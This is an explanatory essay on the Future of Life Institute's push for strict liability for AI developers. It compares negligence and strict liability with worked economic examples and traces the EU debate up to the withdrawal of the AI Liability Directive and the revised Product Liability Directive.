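# The Future of Life Institute's advocacy for strict liability for AI harms

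## What strict liability is and why it might make AI safer

Strict liability is a rule of civil law under which a defendant pays for harm it caused even if it took every reasonable precaution. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014 that works on large-scale risks from powerful technology, wants legislators to apply this rule to developers of general-purpose AI systems, which can do many distinct tasks, including some they weren't specifically trained to do. In its statement *Our mission*, FLI says that companies are developing frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, in an unsafe and unaccountable way. It argued for strict liability to the European Commission in the *FLI Position Paper on AI Liability* (2022).

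Under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, courts already have several rules for deciding who pays after an accident. These rules matter especially for AI in the United States because, as Ramakrishnan pointed out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* in 2026, there is little advance regulation of the most capable models. Until that changes, tort law largely governs them.

### One injury under four rules

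Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model (making it the developer) and runs a medical chatbot on that model (making it the deployer too). A man with weak kidneys asks the chatbot which painkiller he can take. It recommends a dose that is dangerous for him, and he ends up on dialysis.

The usual rule in American and English courts is negligence, the most common form of fault-based liability. Under fault-based liability, an injured person collects only if the defendant was careless or meant the harm. The patient has to prove that he was injured, that the company failed to take due care, and that this failure caused his injury. The well-known formula for due care comes from a 1940s case in which several barges broke loose from a Manhattan pier with nobody aboard. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept a man on the barge. He reasoned that an owner is careless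 when the burden of a precaution (B) is smaller than the probability of the accident (P) times the loss (L), or B < PL. Harvard's *Economic Analysis of Alternative Standards of Liability in Accident Law* refines the formula by having the court weigh each further precaution against the further harm it prevents. This matters for software because a developer can always run one more test. If a filter for kidney patients would have cost $1 million and prevented $3 million in expected injuries, leaving it out was negligent. If the filter would have cost $5 million, leaving it out was not negligent, and the patient bears his own loss.

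The company's natural reply is that it did what careful developers do, and courts give that some weight. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), courts generally treat a breach of industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, while compliance with regulation usually helps a defendant but does not by itself clear it. The law professor Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, is more pessimistic about victims' chances. He thinks a developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability for a scam carried out with its model, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

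Reversing the burden of proof leaves the standard of care the same, but the court presumes that the company fell short of it unless the company proves otherwise. The company can overcome this rebuttable presumption with test records that show it met the standard. The reversal changes who wins when there is little evidence about the company's care. A patient cannot see the code or the training data, so under ordinary negligence he loses for lack of proof, whereas under a reversed burden the company loses if it cannot document its care. The patient still has to prove that the chatbot caused his injury, unless the legislature adds a second presumption about causation.

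Lawyers often call product liability, a maker's liability for a defective product, strict, but the term is misleading. The patient need not show that anyone was careless, but he usually must show a defect. If a factory contaminates one bottle of a drug, the maker's liability for that bottle is strict. A chatbot seldom has this kind of defect, since its users all talk to the same model, so the patient would have to challenge the design or the warnings. For those defects, as *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) recounts, American law has moved back toward negligence by requiring the claimant to show a reasonable alternative design or the lack of an adequate warning. The company can answer that nobody knew how to build a safer chatbot, or that the screen told the patient to see a doctor. It may also argue that a chatbot is not a product at all. Van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law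 on that point in 2024, and the most common answer was that software counts as a product only when it is part of a physical one.

Under strict liability, the patient has to prove only his injury and its cause. The company can no longer defend itself with its test records or by showing that no safer design existed. The model jury instruction in Illinois Courts' *Ultrahazardous Activities*, written for work such as blasting, makes the defendant liable for injuries it proximately causes "regardless of the amount of care used". But the same instruction has an optional exception for people who knew the danger and voluntarily exposed themselves to it, and a patient who ignored a clear warning may lose some or all of his claim.

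Under all four rules, he must still prove causation. His kidneys may have been failing anyway, or he might have taken the same dose on a friend's advice. The Dyers, a family who sued a blasting company over damage to their property, persuaded Maine's highest court to adopt strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. In its opinion, reprinted by Open Casebook, the court still sent the case back to the trial court because the parties disputed whether the blasting had caused the damage. Causation can be much harder to trace with AI. If a criminal uses an AI system to help steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

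### How careful, and how much

People can defend strict liability simply as fair to victims, but the argument that it prevents accidents comes mostly from economics. In *The Economic Structure of Tort Law*, Landes and Posner (1987) treated tort law as a system for getting people to invest the right amount in safety. The most important distinction here is between the level of care and the level of activity, which *Sharing Residual Liability* credits to two 1980 papers, one by Polinsky and the other Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. A driver's speed is a matter of care, while his level of activity is the number of miles he drives. Every extra mile adds some risk, however well he drives.

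Negligence and strict liability lead injurers to take the same level of care. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, imagines an accident that costs 100. It has a 15% chance of happening if the injurer does nothing, 10% if he spends 3 on precautions and 8% if he spends 6. Adding precautions to expected losses gives totals of 15, 13 and 14, so the middle option is best for society. A strictly liable injurer chooses the middle option because he pays the whole total himself. Under negligence, if the court sets due care at the middle option, he also chooses it, because he can spend 3 and owe no damages, or do nothing and expect to pay 15.

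The two rules part over activity. In the notation of Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, let x be the cost of care each time someone engages in an activity, p(x) the chance of an accident, h the harm, z the number of times he does it and b(z) his benefit. Under strict liability he maximises

b(z) − z(x + p(x)h),

which is also what society would want him to maximise. Under negligence a careful injurer owes no damages, so he maximises b(z) − zx. The expected harm p(x)h has dropped out of his sum, and he carries on past the point where another round does more harm than good. In the 2002 example, the third round brings the injurer 9 in extra benefit, costs him 3 in care and inflicts 10 in expected losses on others. If he is strictly liable he stops after two. Under negligence he goes ahead with the third.

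A court could in principle close this gap by asking whether the activity was worth doing at all. Courts rarely try, because they would have to know how much each trip or explosion was worth to the person responsible. Weil gives the example of a driver who runs someone over in a large SUV. The court will ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed so big a car or whether the trip justified the risk. Weil expects that courts in AI cases will likewise not examine the decision to train and deploy a poorly understood system.

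In a hypothetical example, a company earns $10 million from releasing an AI system. Without testing, the release has a 3% chance of causing an accident that does $1 billion in harm. Testing costs $2 million and cuts that chance to 1.5%.

| Company's choice | Expected harm to others | Company's expected result under negligence | Company's expected result under strict liability | Expected result for society |
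|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release without testing | 30 | 10 − 30 = −20 | 10 − 30 = −20 | −20 |
| Test, then release | 15 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 2 − 15 = −7 | −7 |
| Do not release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose testing a model costs a company 2 and prevents 15 in expected harm, so a company that skips the test is clearly negligent. Under a negligence rule, the company therefore tests the model, releases it and makes a profit of 8, while victims bear the remaining expected harm of 15. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay for that harm, so it would expect to lose 7 by releasing the tested model and decides not to release it.

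Strict liability is not a ban. If the model earned 20, the company would expect a profit of 20 − 2 − 15 = 3, so it would release the model and pay anyone who was hurt. It would also have a reason to look for precautions that courts had not required. Suppose a further safeguard cost 4 and cut the chance of an accident to 0.2%. Expected harm would fall to 2, and the original model, which earned 10, would make a profit of 10 − 2 − 4 − 2 = 2. Under negligence, the safeguard would only cut the company's profit from 8 to 4, unless the court's standard of care included it. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) makes the same point about a construction firm with an old crane. If the firm must pay for any accident, it may well buy a newer and safer crane, whereas under negligence it can count on victims having trouble proving that it needed one.

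The table rests on four assumptions. The first is that courts set the right standard of care, which here means testing. If they required less, negligence would do worse than the table shows, and if they treated the release itself as careless, negligence would have the same result as strict liability. The second is that victims can prove causation. If only half of the harm led to successful claims, the expected bill under strict liability would fall to 7.5, and the company would release the tested model for an expected profit of 0.5. The third is that the company can pay the full 1,000, which is doubtful for many developers. The fourth is that the release has no benefits beyond the 10 that the company earns. Van der Merwe and colleagues doubt this for AI, which they expect to bring large benefits to people who never pay the developer. If such people gained 8 from the release, society would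 have a net gain of 1, but strict liability would still prevent the release.

Victims also choose their activities, and those who expect full compensation have less reason to avoid risk. Shavell concludes that strict liability is the better rule only where the injurer's activity matters more than the victim's. That condition fits a hospital whose computers go down in an AI-assisted cyberattack better than it fits a patient who chose to ask a chatbot about his pills. It is also uncertain how strongly companies respond to liability. In 2002, Shavell called the empirical research on liability and accidents "somewhat limited", and the specific studies he listed were about cars.

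### Blasting, wild animals and frontier AI

American law already applies strict liability to a short list of dangerous activities. Courts often follow the Restatement of Torts, a summary of tort law published by the American Law Institute. Its third edition, as reproduced in a Lewis & Clark Law School class outline, defines an activity as abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. Blasting is the standard example, because few people do it and even a careful crew can send rock through a neighbour's roof.

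A related rule makes keepers of wild animals strictly liable, but only for the kind of harm that makes the animals dangerous. Simons (2009), in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*, quotes an illustration from the second *Restatement* about a tame bear. If the bear mauls a passer-by, its keeper is liable whatever precautions he took. If it escapes and falls asleep on a dark road, and a careful driver runs into it, the keeper is liable to the driver only if he was negligent in letting it out.

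The economic argument explains these rules fairly well, since a tiger owner who must pay for every bite has reason to consider not keeping a tiger. But Simons finds that the third Restatement gives more weight to fairness than to this argument, especially to the fact that a few people are imposing an unusual risk on neighbours who impose nothing similar in return.

Weil argues that courts can and should put frontier AI in the same class as dynamite and pet tigers. A handful of companies build these systems, nobody fully understands them, and the best available precautions may leave a serious danger in place. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that developing and releasing frontier models "could conceivably qualify", for instance if the models become able to carry out cyberattacks on their own. They add that a court might refuse, because judges are reluctant to extend strict liability to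 new activities and typically don't apply it to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left the manufacturer's hands. A company that runs a model on its own servers could hardly use that defence, but it is much stronger for the developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter.

The requirement that the activity be uncommon could also be an obstacle. Shavell notes that under the Restatement even a single company's activity may count as common if it is pervasive in the community, as with gas pipelines. A developer whose chatbot is on most people's phones could argue that the same applies to it. Shavell thinks the requirement is a mistake and would keep only the test of dangerousness. States also differ in which version of the doctrine they follow. The second Restatement, which Maine adopted in the Dyers' case, lets a court count an activity's value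 to the community against strict liability, and AI developers would have many benefits to cite. The third Restatement dropped that factor.

A legislature can impose strict liability by statute without deciding whether a language model is legally comparable to a dangerous animal. FLI took its proposals to lawmakers, first in the European Union and later in US states.

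## FLI's proposals for European law, 2021 to 2023

By the time FLI wrote to the European Commission about liability in 2021, an expert group and the European Parliament had both recommended strict liability for some AI systems. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, an independent panel set up by the Commission, published *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* in 2019. The panel thought strict liability should depend on whether a technology could cause significant harm, comparable to the harm from cars and other things already under strict liability, and not merely on whether it was new. For the time being this mainly meant machines that move through public spaces, such as drones and delivery robots. If a factory robot left the building and ran into someone on the street, the factory should pay without proof of fault. A surgical robot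 might not qualify, because it stays in one place and its patients already have claims under contract.

The panel wanted to put this liability on the operator, meaning whoever controls the risk and benefits from it. With a self-driving car, that might be the owner or the company that keeps updating the software, whichever has more control. Victims would generally still have to prove what caused their injury. But if the machine had kept no log, or the victim could not get reasonable access to the log, the court would presume whatever the missing information should have proved.

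In October 2020 the Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law along similar lines. The draft in the European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) would make operators strictly liable for harm from listed high-risk systems and require them to carry insurance. Operators of all other systems would have to prove that they had been careful. Contract terms limiting victims' rights would be void. According to the European Parliament's summary, the resolution passed by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions.

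The draft also capped an operator's total liability for any one malfunction at €2 million for deaths and injuries and €1 million for property damage and certain other losses. If a malfunction injured 100 people, they would receive an average of at most €20,000 each. These caps remove much of the economic argument for strict liability, because an operator that might cause €1 billion in harm would owe at most €3 million without proof of fault.

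### How FLI came to strict liability

In 2021, Claire Boine, FLI's in-house expert on AI law, wrote *FLI Feedback on new EU rules for AI liability*, which mostly proposed making claims easier under the kinds of rules Europe already had. Boine pointed out that someone rejected for a job by an algorithm cannot prove discrimination without data on the other applicants. She wanted to reverse the burden of proof and to stop companies from using contracts to shift their responsibility onto users. She also wanted to let victims claim for immaterial damage (harm such as discrimination or loss of privacy, rather than bodily, property or financial loss).

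Boine also criticised the development-risk defence, which frees a manufacturer from liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when the product went on sale. She feared that companies would use it to escape liability for systems that keep learning after release. Five EU countries, including France and Spain, had already departed from the defence, and a software company can often fix a newly discovered fault with an update, which costs less than a recall.

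Boine's support for strict liability went no further than the expert group's. She endorsed it for technology that carries an increased risk to others, such as robots in public spaces. She also credited fault-based rules with giving companies a reason to put safety first.

In September 2022, the European Commission published two proposals of its own. One was to revise the EU's product liability rules. The other, the *AI Liability Directive* (2022), would have helped people who sue over AI under national fault-based law. The Commission formally withdrew the directive in October 2025, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026).

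Suppose recruitment software automatically rejects a woman's job application, and she suspects that it marks women down. Recruitment is a high-risk use under the EU's AI Act, so the directive would have let her ask the developer for its records and go to court if it refused. If she had enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court could have ordered the developer to disclose what she needed, with protection for trade secrets. If she sued and the developer defied the order, the court would have presumed that the developer had breached the duty in question, such as the duty to train the system on data of adequate quality. The developer could have tried to rebut that presumption.

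She would also have had to connect the developer's carelessness to her loss, and the directive offered a rebuttable presumption of causation to help. Once she had established the fault, and it seemed reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the software's output, the court would have presumed that it did. The developer could have blocked the presumption by showing that she already had enough evidence and expertise to prove the connection herself. She would still have had to prove that the output caused her loss. The directive would not have applied at all if a manager had looked at the software's score and then made his own decision, because the Commission reasoned that causation is no harder to prove than usual when a person merely takes a machine's advice into account. On that reasoning, a court might also have refused to apply the directive to the kidney patient who took the dose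 his chatbot recommended.

FLI replied in November 2022 with a paper by Claudia Prettner, its EU policy representative, which it announced in its *FLI November 2022 Newsletter*. FLI now asked for strict liability for every high-risk or general-purpose system, and a reversed burden of proof for the rest. Prettner argued that a court might not know how careful the developer of a general-purpose system should have been, for instance when a healthcare chatbot encourages a patient to self-harm. Legislators had often imposed strict liability for new dangers, such as motor vehicles and pipelines, and she thought they should do so again.

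Prettner cited both the expert group and the Parliament in support. Both had accepted the principle of strict liability, but the expert group was thinking mainly of vehicles and drones, and the Parliament of autonomous systems that harm people at random. FLI extended a rule meant largely for dangerous machines to models that generate text, though neither body had proposed strict liability for every general-purpose model.

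A year later, Fernandez (2023) narrowed the demand in *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence*. She kept strict liability for general-purpose systems and set a threshold of 10²³ computing operations used in training, which was low enough to cover Meta's Llama 2 and several older models. She proposed moving other high-risk systems to fault-based liability with a reversed burden of proof, because they do not necessarily share the autonomy of general-purpose systems and the AI Act would regulate them closely anyway.

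| Type of system | Boine, 2021 | Prettner, 2022 | Fernandez, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | No separate rule | Strict liability | Strict liability above 10²³ training operations |
| Other high-risk | Strict liability for technology with increased risk, such as robots in public spaces | Strict liability | Fault, with a reversed burden of proof |
| All others | Fault, with a reversed burden of proof | Fault, with a reversed burden of proof | Fault, which courts presume if the developer broke AI Act safety standards |
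| Open-weight | No separate rule | No separate rule | Covered, whether commercial or not |

The change is not quite complete. Fernandez still presents her reasons as supporting strict liability for both high-risk and general-purpose systems, which looks like a remnant of the 2022 position. She also recommends reversing the burden of proof only where a developer has failed to comply with the AI Act. The reversal helps victims much less if they have to prove that failure first.

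Prettner and Fernandez both wanted EU law to define which kinds of damage victims could claim for. The Commission had left this to national laws, which differ. France and Belgium treat immaterial damage like any other, whereas Germany and Italy generally compensate it only where the law expressly provides for it. A victim of discrimination by a credit-scoring system might therefore receive compensation in one country but not in another.

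They also wanted the directive to cover harm to society as a whole, which is harder to fit into civil law. Fernandez's example is a faked recording that appeared two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, in which a party leader seemed to be plotting to rig the vote. As she says, no individual suffered material damage, which leaves nobody with an obvious claim. She points to representative actions, in which an organisation sues on behalf of many consumers, but a court would still have to put a price on damage to an election.

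### Open-weight models

The draft product liability rules exempted free and open-source software that developers supply non-commercially. Fernandez also feared that this exemption would set a precedent for the AI Liability Directive, and she asked legislators to cover open-weight models explicitly, even when nobody makes money from them.

Fernandez mainly argues that a developer cannot take back a model once it has published the parameters. A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a criminal who misuses it or repair a weak safeguard. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither for copies already in circulation, and anyone who has a copy can remove the safeguards. American judges tend not to hold manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous objects that have left their control, but Fernandez sees this loss of control as a reason to impose liability. The economic argument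 partly supports her, because the developer still decides whether to publish and would take later misuse into account if it had to pay for it.

However, a university or volunteer project that gives a model away earns no revenue from it to pay damages with. Most of the benefit goes to other people, so strict liability could prevent releases that would do more good than harm. Fernandez would consider a limited exemption for academic researchers, but only if they keep the model under strict access controls and do not pass it on to third parties. The exemption would therefore cover studying a model but not publishing it.

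### Would a milder rule do?

Fernandez gives three reasons for strict liability, and milder rules could deal with two of them nearly as well.

Fernandez begins with how little victims know about a system's testing and training data. A reversed burden of proof would deal with much of this problem, and she recommends one for other high-risk systems for the same reason. Strict liability produces a different result only when the company can prove that it was careful and its system hurt someone anyway. Fernandez believes that the company should pay even then. That may be right, but it is a judgement about who should bear the loss, and the victim's lack of information is not enough to justify it.

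Strict liability makes causation easier to prove. Under the Commission's proposal, the job applicant had to establish a fault that had probably influenced the software. Under strict liability, she would not have to prove a fault or its influence on the software, only that the output harmed her. A victim of online fraud who cannot tell which company's model the fraudster used would still be unable to prove that.

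Fernandez's second argument, that courts cannot tell how much care is enough, is stronger. There is no agreed line between a safe and an unsafe general-purpose system. Judges in patent cases can call experts to explain the technology, but even machine learning specialists struggle to explain why a large model produced a particular answer. Reversing the burden of proof helps little, because a court must know how much care the company owed before it can decide whether the company has proved it took that care. Under strict liability, the court does not have to decide how much care was owed. The argument will be weaker if regulators and industry agree on what a careful developer should do.

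Her own scheme also reintroduces part of the question. She proposes joint and several liability, under which the victim could collect the whole sum from any of the companies involved, and the companies would then settle their shares among themselves. Those shares would depend partly on what each company knew about the danger, with model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's risks, as evidence. This could backfire, because a developer that expects its warnings to increase its share of the damages has a reason to write fewer of them.

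The third reason is that developers use contracts to push liability onto their customers. In 2023 FLI examined the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI. All five offered their services "as is", disclaimed warranties of quality or accuracy and refused to pay for most kinds of damages. All except Meta also limited their liability to $200 or less, or to what the customer had paid. OpenAI's limit was $100 or the customer's fees for the previous twelve months, whichever was greater.

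Under such terms, a small European company that builds recruitment software on one of these models might have to compensate the rejected applicant and then recover almost nothing from the model's developer. But the applicant never agreed to the terms, so they do not prevent her from suing the developer. Fernandez acknowledges that such exclusions are not always enforceable even against customers. A legislature could protect the small company without strict liability, by making the exclusions void and giving the company a right to recover its loss from the developer. Boine had asked for a ban on exclusion clauses two years earlier, when FLI was still content with a reversed burden of proof for most software.

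Fernandez makes her best argument separately from the other three, in little more than a sentence and a footnote. She argues that general-purpose systems impose risks on others even when developers take proper care, and that only strict liability gives developers a reason to scale back their activity. Neither a reversed burden of proof nor a ban on exclusion clauses would do that.

### The case for fault

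The Commission had considered strict liability with compulsory insurance but decided to wait, because it wanted to begin with the least intrusive measures. It rejected even a reversed burden of proof because the added liability might hamper innovation and discourage companies from using AI. Most businesses that responded to its consultation thought strict liability disproportionate. The Commission also pointed to differences between national legal traditions, and it said that AI products capable of endangering the public's life, health or property were "not yet widely available on the market". Countries would have had two years to put the directive into national law, and the Commission planned to review strict liability five years after that deadline, about seven years after the directive took effect.

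FLI answered some of this in its papers. Prettner objected that the consultation as a whole had favoured strict liability and that the Commission had reduced consumer protection by choosing otherwise. She also argued that liability encourages innovation in safer products and makes the public more willing to accept them. That is plausible, but legislators would still not know how many useful products strict liability would keep off the market. The Commission had no good figure for this either. It estimated that its preferred option would add €500 million to €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market, but much of that gain would come from more uniform rules across countries.

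The claim that dangerous products were not yet widely available soon became harder to defend. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the Commission published its proposal. By November 2023, Fernandez could quote OpenAI's warning that GPT-4 was capable of giving advice on planning attacks. The warning shows that OpenAI had put a product on the market knowing about a serious risk, though it does not show how often people come to harm.

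In *The European AI Liability Directives*, the law professor Hacker (2023) took a position between FLI's and the Commission's. He accepted much of the argument for strict liability, including its effect on activity levels and the difficulty courts have with complex technology. But he would apply it only to high-risk systems that should never cause harm when they work properly, such as self-driving cars and medical AI. Recruitment and credit-scoring systems are different because even a perfect one will reject unqualified applicants, and if causation were enough for liability, each of them could demand compensation. For these systems, Hacker would have courts presume fault and causation but let a company defend itself by showing that its software had worked properly and treated the applicant fairly.

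This is a serious objection to FLI's 2022 position, which put all high-risk systems under strict liability. The 2023 paper largely avoids it for specialised recruitment software by moving to a reversed burden of proof. But if a company builds the same tool on a large general-purpose model, FLI's strict liability applies again. A legislature could limit the developer's liability to unlawful discrimination rather than every rejection. The court would then have to decide whether the software had treated the applicant fairly, which is close to the inquiry that strict liability was meant to avoid.

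Hacker also opposed strict liability for general-purpose models regardless of how they are used. A single model might serve 1,000 applications, of which only one is high-risk, and he feared that liability for all of them could be prohibitively expensive. He would therefore hold the developer strictly liable only when someone uses the model for a high-risk purpose of the kind that should not cause harm, and would make the company deploying it jointly liable. Against this, Fernandez notes that people can use general-purpose systems to write code or create weapons, and that the AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not cover all the dangerous ones. If a criminal used a chatbot to write the software for an attack on a hospital, Hacker's limit could leave the patients with only a fault-based claim, although they had no say in the matter and no way to protect themselves.

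Hacker and Fernandez also disagree about insurance. Hacker would cap strict liability so that companies can insure against it, and would subsidise smaller firms' premiums. Fernandez rejects any cap for developers of general-purpose or high-risk systems. A cap would make insurance easier to buy, but developers would have little reason to worry about how far damage might exceed the cap.

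## The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive and what European law covers now

When Fernandez's paper appeared in November 2023, the Parliament had put the AI Liability Directive aside until the EU finished the AI Act. In July 2024 the European Commission submitted a new version that matched the Act's wording. According to Sasdelli's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, this version gave more responsibility to companies that deploy AI, but EU governments had never shown much interest in the directive. The EU was also extending its product liability rules to software, which led some people to question whether it needed a second law.

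At the request of the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, the European Parliamentary Research Service published a study of the directive on 19 September 2024. As Stieffatre reported in *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability*, the service favoured a much wider law that would cover general-purpose AI and other software. It also urged the Commission to take account of the Parliament's 2020 call for strict liability for high-risk systems. It preferred a regulation, which applies directly in every EU country, to a directive, which each country has to write into its own law. These changes would have moved the EU towards FLI's position, although the study discussed a mixture of fault-based and strict liability rather than FLI's single strict rule for large general-purpose models.

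Axel Voss, the German centre-right MEP steering the directive through the Parliament, planned to publish a draft report in June 2025 and hold the final vote in February 2026. On 29 January 2025, a group of industry associations asked the EU to drop the proposal (Orgalim, *Industry Coalition Calls for Withdrawal of AI Liability Directive*, 2025). On 11 February, before Voss had published his draft, the Commission adopted its work programme for the year, which listed the directive for withdrawal. The Commission's reason was "no foreseeable agreement" (quoted in IAPP, *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*). It said it would assess whether to make another proposal or try a different approach.

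Voss blamed lobbying by large technology companies. The announcement also coincided with a summit in Paris at which US Vice President JD Vance criticised European technology rules. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers, users see EU's AI liability law dropped* that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, had pushed strongly for the withdrawal, while Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for the directive, was not fully invested in defending it. The Commission's stated reason is still believable, because governments had been lukewarm for more than two years. But the Commission gave up on an agreement before the Parliament and governments had started to negotiate one. Kroet noted in *Commission should work on new AI Liability rules, civil society groups say* that the Parliament had not voted on the directive and governments had not officially decided on a position.

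Voss's own centre-right group supported the withdrawal, as did the liberal Renew group and the right-wing Patriots on the Internal Market Committee. That committee's opinion, published in May 2025, called the directive premature and unnecessary. Voss instead joined Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who had helped lead the negotiations on the AI Act, in a letter asking the Commission to include an updated directive in its next package of digital laws (Agence Europe, *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*).

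The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025 and made it official on 6 October, when its *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025) appeared in the EU's Official Journal. In December, Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected a proposal to challenge the decision in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

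### Duplication, gaps and 27 national laws

The industry associations argued that the directive would add complexity and uncertainty to already intricate rules. Opponents could point to the AI Act, which already set safety requirements for risky systems, and to the revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which already let people claim for injuries from defective software.

Those two laws help the kidney patient more than the rejected job applicant. Product liability does not cover discrimination. A regulator could fine a company for breaking the AI Act, but the applicant would not receive the money.

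In BEUC's *Open Letter to the European Commission on the announced withdrawal* (2025), dated 7 April, consumer and digital rights groups asked for a new law with at least some liability without fault. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, signed it with ARTICLE 19, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, CDT Europe, Enforce and Mozilla. They gave the example of a person whose insurer uses a discriminatory AI system. The customer knows the insurer, but product liability allows no claim against a business that merely uses another company's system. The groups thought fault-based rules would not help such people enough.

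They also argued that liability rules add no costs for companies before a product reaches the market, because the rules apply only once someone is harmed. This is true of paperwork, but a company that expects to pay damages will take that expense into account before release, which is much of why FLI wants liability.

Supporters and critics of the withdrawal both said they were simplifying the law. Voss warned in a post that AI companies would now face a "patchwork of 27 different national legal systems" (quoted in Coulter, 2025, *EU scraps proposed AI rules in wake of Paris summit*). Virkkunen argued that the directive itself would have led to different rules in different countries, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). Like Voss, Nannini (2025) argued in *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* that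 the withdrawal increases complexity. He said it does the most damage to small European companies, because large foreign ones can afford to deal with 27 legal systems.

The withdrawal added no complexity, since the 27 sets of national rules already existed. The EU lost a chance to reduce that complexity, though perhaps not a very good chance. The directive would have given courts common rules on disclosure and causation, but each country would still have decided what counted as fault and which kinds of damage victims could claim for. Cristina Frattone, in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), concludes that companies would have continued to need experts in national law, so the withdrawal hurt victims more than businesses. Nannini's argument therefore supports a regulation with common rules on fault and damage better than it supports the directive that the Commission dropped.

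It is also unclear how much the national differences matter. Peter Craddock, a lawyer who advises companies, told IAPP that they do not usually lead to massively different outcomes. That seems more likely to be true for physical injuries than for discrimination, since countries disagree about whether to compensate immaterial damage.

### A second study for the Parliament

On 24 July 2025, eight days after the Commission approved the withdrawal, the Parliament published a study by the law professor Andrea Bertolini, which CADE's *EU study calls for overhaul of AI liability rules* summarises. Bertolini thought neither the revised Product Liability Directive nor the abandoned proposal was adequate, and he recommended a much stronger law that would impose strict liability for high-risk AI systems.

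Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, describes how this would work. The developer, the deployer or both would pay for any "physical or virtual harm" the system caused, depending on how far each was involved. They could not defend themselves by showing that they had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously. They would escape liability only in cases of force majeure (an extraordinary outside event) or, possibly, if the victim had behaved recklessly. The law would not cap damages.

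Bertolini would include deployers because they serve many people and are well placed to investigate what went wrong. They could also combine many small losses into one claim against the manufacturer. The job applicant could sue the employer that rejected her and would not need to find out who built its software. But the contract terms that FLI had complained about might keep a small employer from recovering much from the developer.

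Bertolini and FLI both wanted strict liability, but for almost opposite sets of systems. FLI's 2023 paper applied it to large general-purpose models and left other high-risk systems under fault-based liability. If a criminal used a general-purpose chatbot to write malicious software, FLI's rule would apply to the developer, but Bertolini's probably would not. Bertolini's proposal also has the problem Hacker had identified with strict liability for recruitment software, which harms unsuccessful applicants even when it works perfectly.

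### What the revised Product Liability Directive covers

With the AI Liability Directive withdrawn, the revised Product Liability Directive is the main EU law on compensation for harm from AI. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. A chatbot released earlier stays under the 1985 rules unless the company later modifies it so substantially that the law treats it as a new product.

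The directive meets some of FLI's requests, though mostly the less ambitious ones.

| FLI's request | What the revised directive provides | Does it meet the request? |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability for software | Software counts as a product, including AI that people use online | Yes |
| Strict liability for general-purpose AI | Victims need not prove fault but must show a defect; general-purpose AI has no special rule | Partly |
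| Reversed burden of proof | Victims keep the burden, but courts can presume a defect, causation or both | Partly |
| Disclosure of evidence | Courts can order it once a victim has made a plausible claim | Largely |
| Compensation for immaterial damage | Discrimination or loss of privacy alone gives no right to claim | No |
| No development-risk defence | The defence remains, though countries may depart from it | Mostly not |
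| Liability for open-weight models, even non-commercial ones | Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it non-commercially | No |
| No exclusion of liability by contract | Companies cannot limit what they owe to victims, but terms between businesses can still shift the cost | Partly |

The kidney patient would have a much better chance under these rules than under ordinary negligence. He would have to show that the chatbot was not as safe as people are entitled to expect. If the company defied a court order to hand over its test records, the court would presume the chatbot was defective. If the company complied but the evidence was too technical for him to prove his case, the court could presume a defect, causation or both, provided he showed that what it presumed was likely. The company could try to rebut any of these presumptions.

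To avoid liability, the company could still argue that the chatbot was as safe as anyone could expect, or that its dosage advice was only information, which the directive does not count as a product. It could also use the development-risk defence. The directive addresses part of Boine's concern about systems that keep learning, because a company that still controls its software must keep up with what scientists learn after the release. A company can also be liable for a faulty update or for failing to provide a security update, as Januschewsky (2026) explains to Austrian software businesses in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

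These rules give the patient something fairly close to strict liability when the product is defective. They differ more from FLI's proposal when a system is as safe as anyone knows how to make it and still hurts people. The developer would pay for that harm under FLI's proposal, but under the directive it could often leave the loss with the victims. It would then have little of the incentive to scale back that Fernandez wanted developers to have.

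The exemption for open-source software applies only outside commercial activity. A company that gives a model away may still be acting commercially, for instance if it collects personal data in return and uses the data for other purposes. If a manufacturer builds a free model into a commercial product, a victim can sue the manufacturer. But if a volunteer publishes a model and a criminal uses it to harm someone, the victim has no product liability claim against the volunteer. Fernandez had wanted the law to cover such releases.

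The directive also leaves out most financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) considers AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if the agent only loses the customer's money. The directive covers damage to property unless the victim uses it exclusively for business, but it does not cover the loss of data that the victim uses even partly for work.

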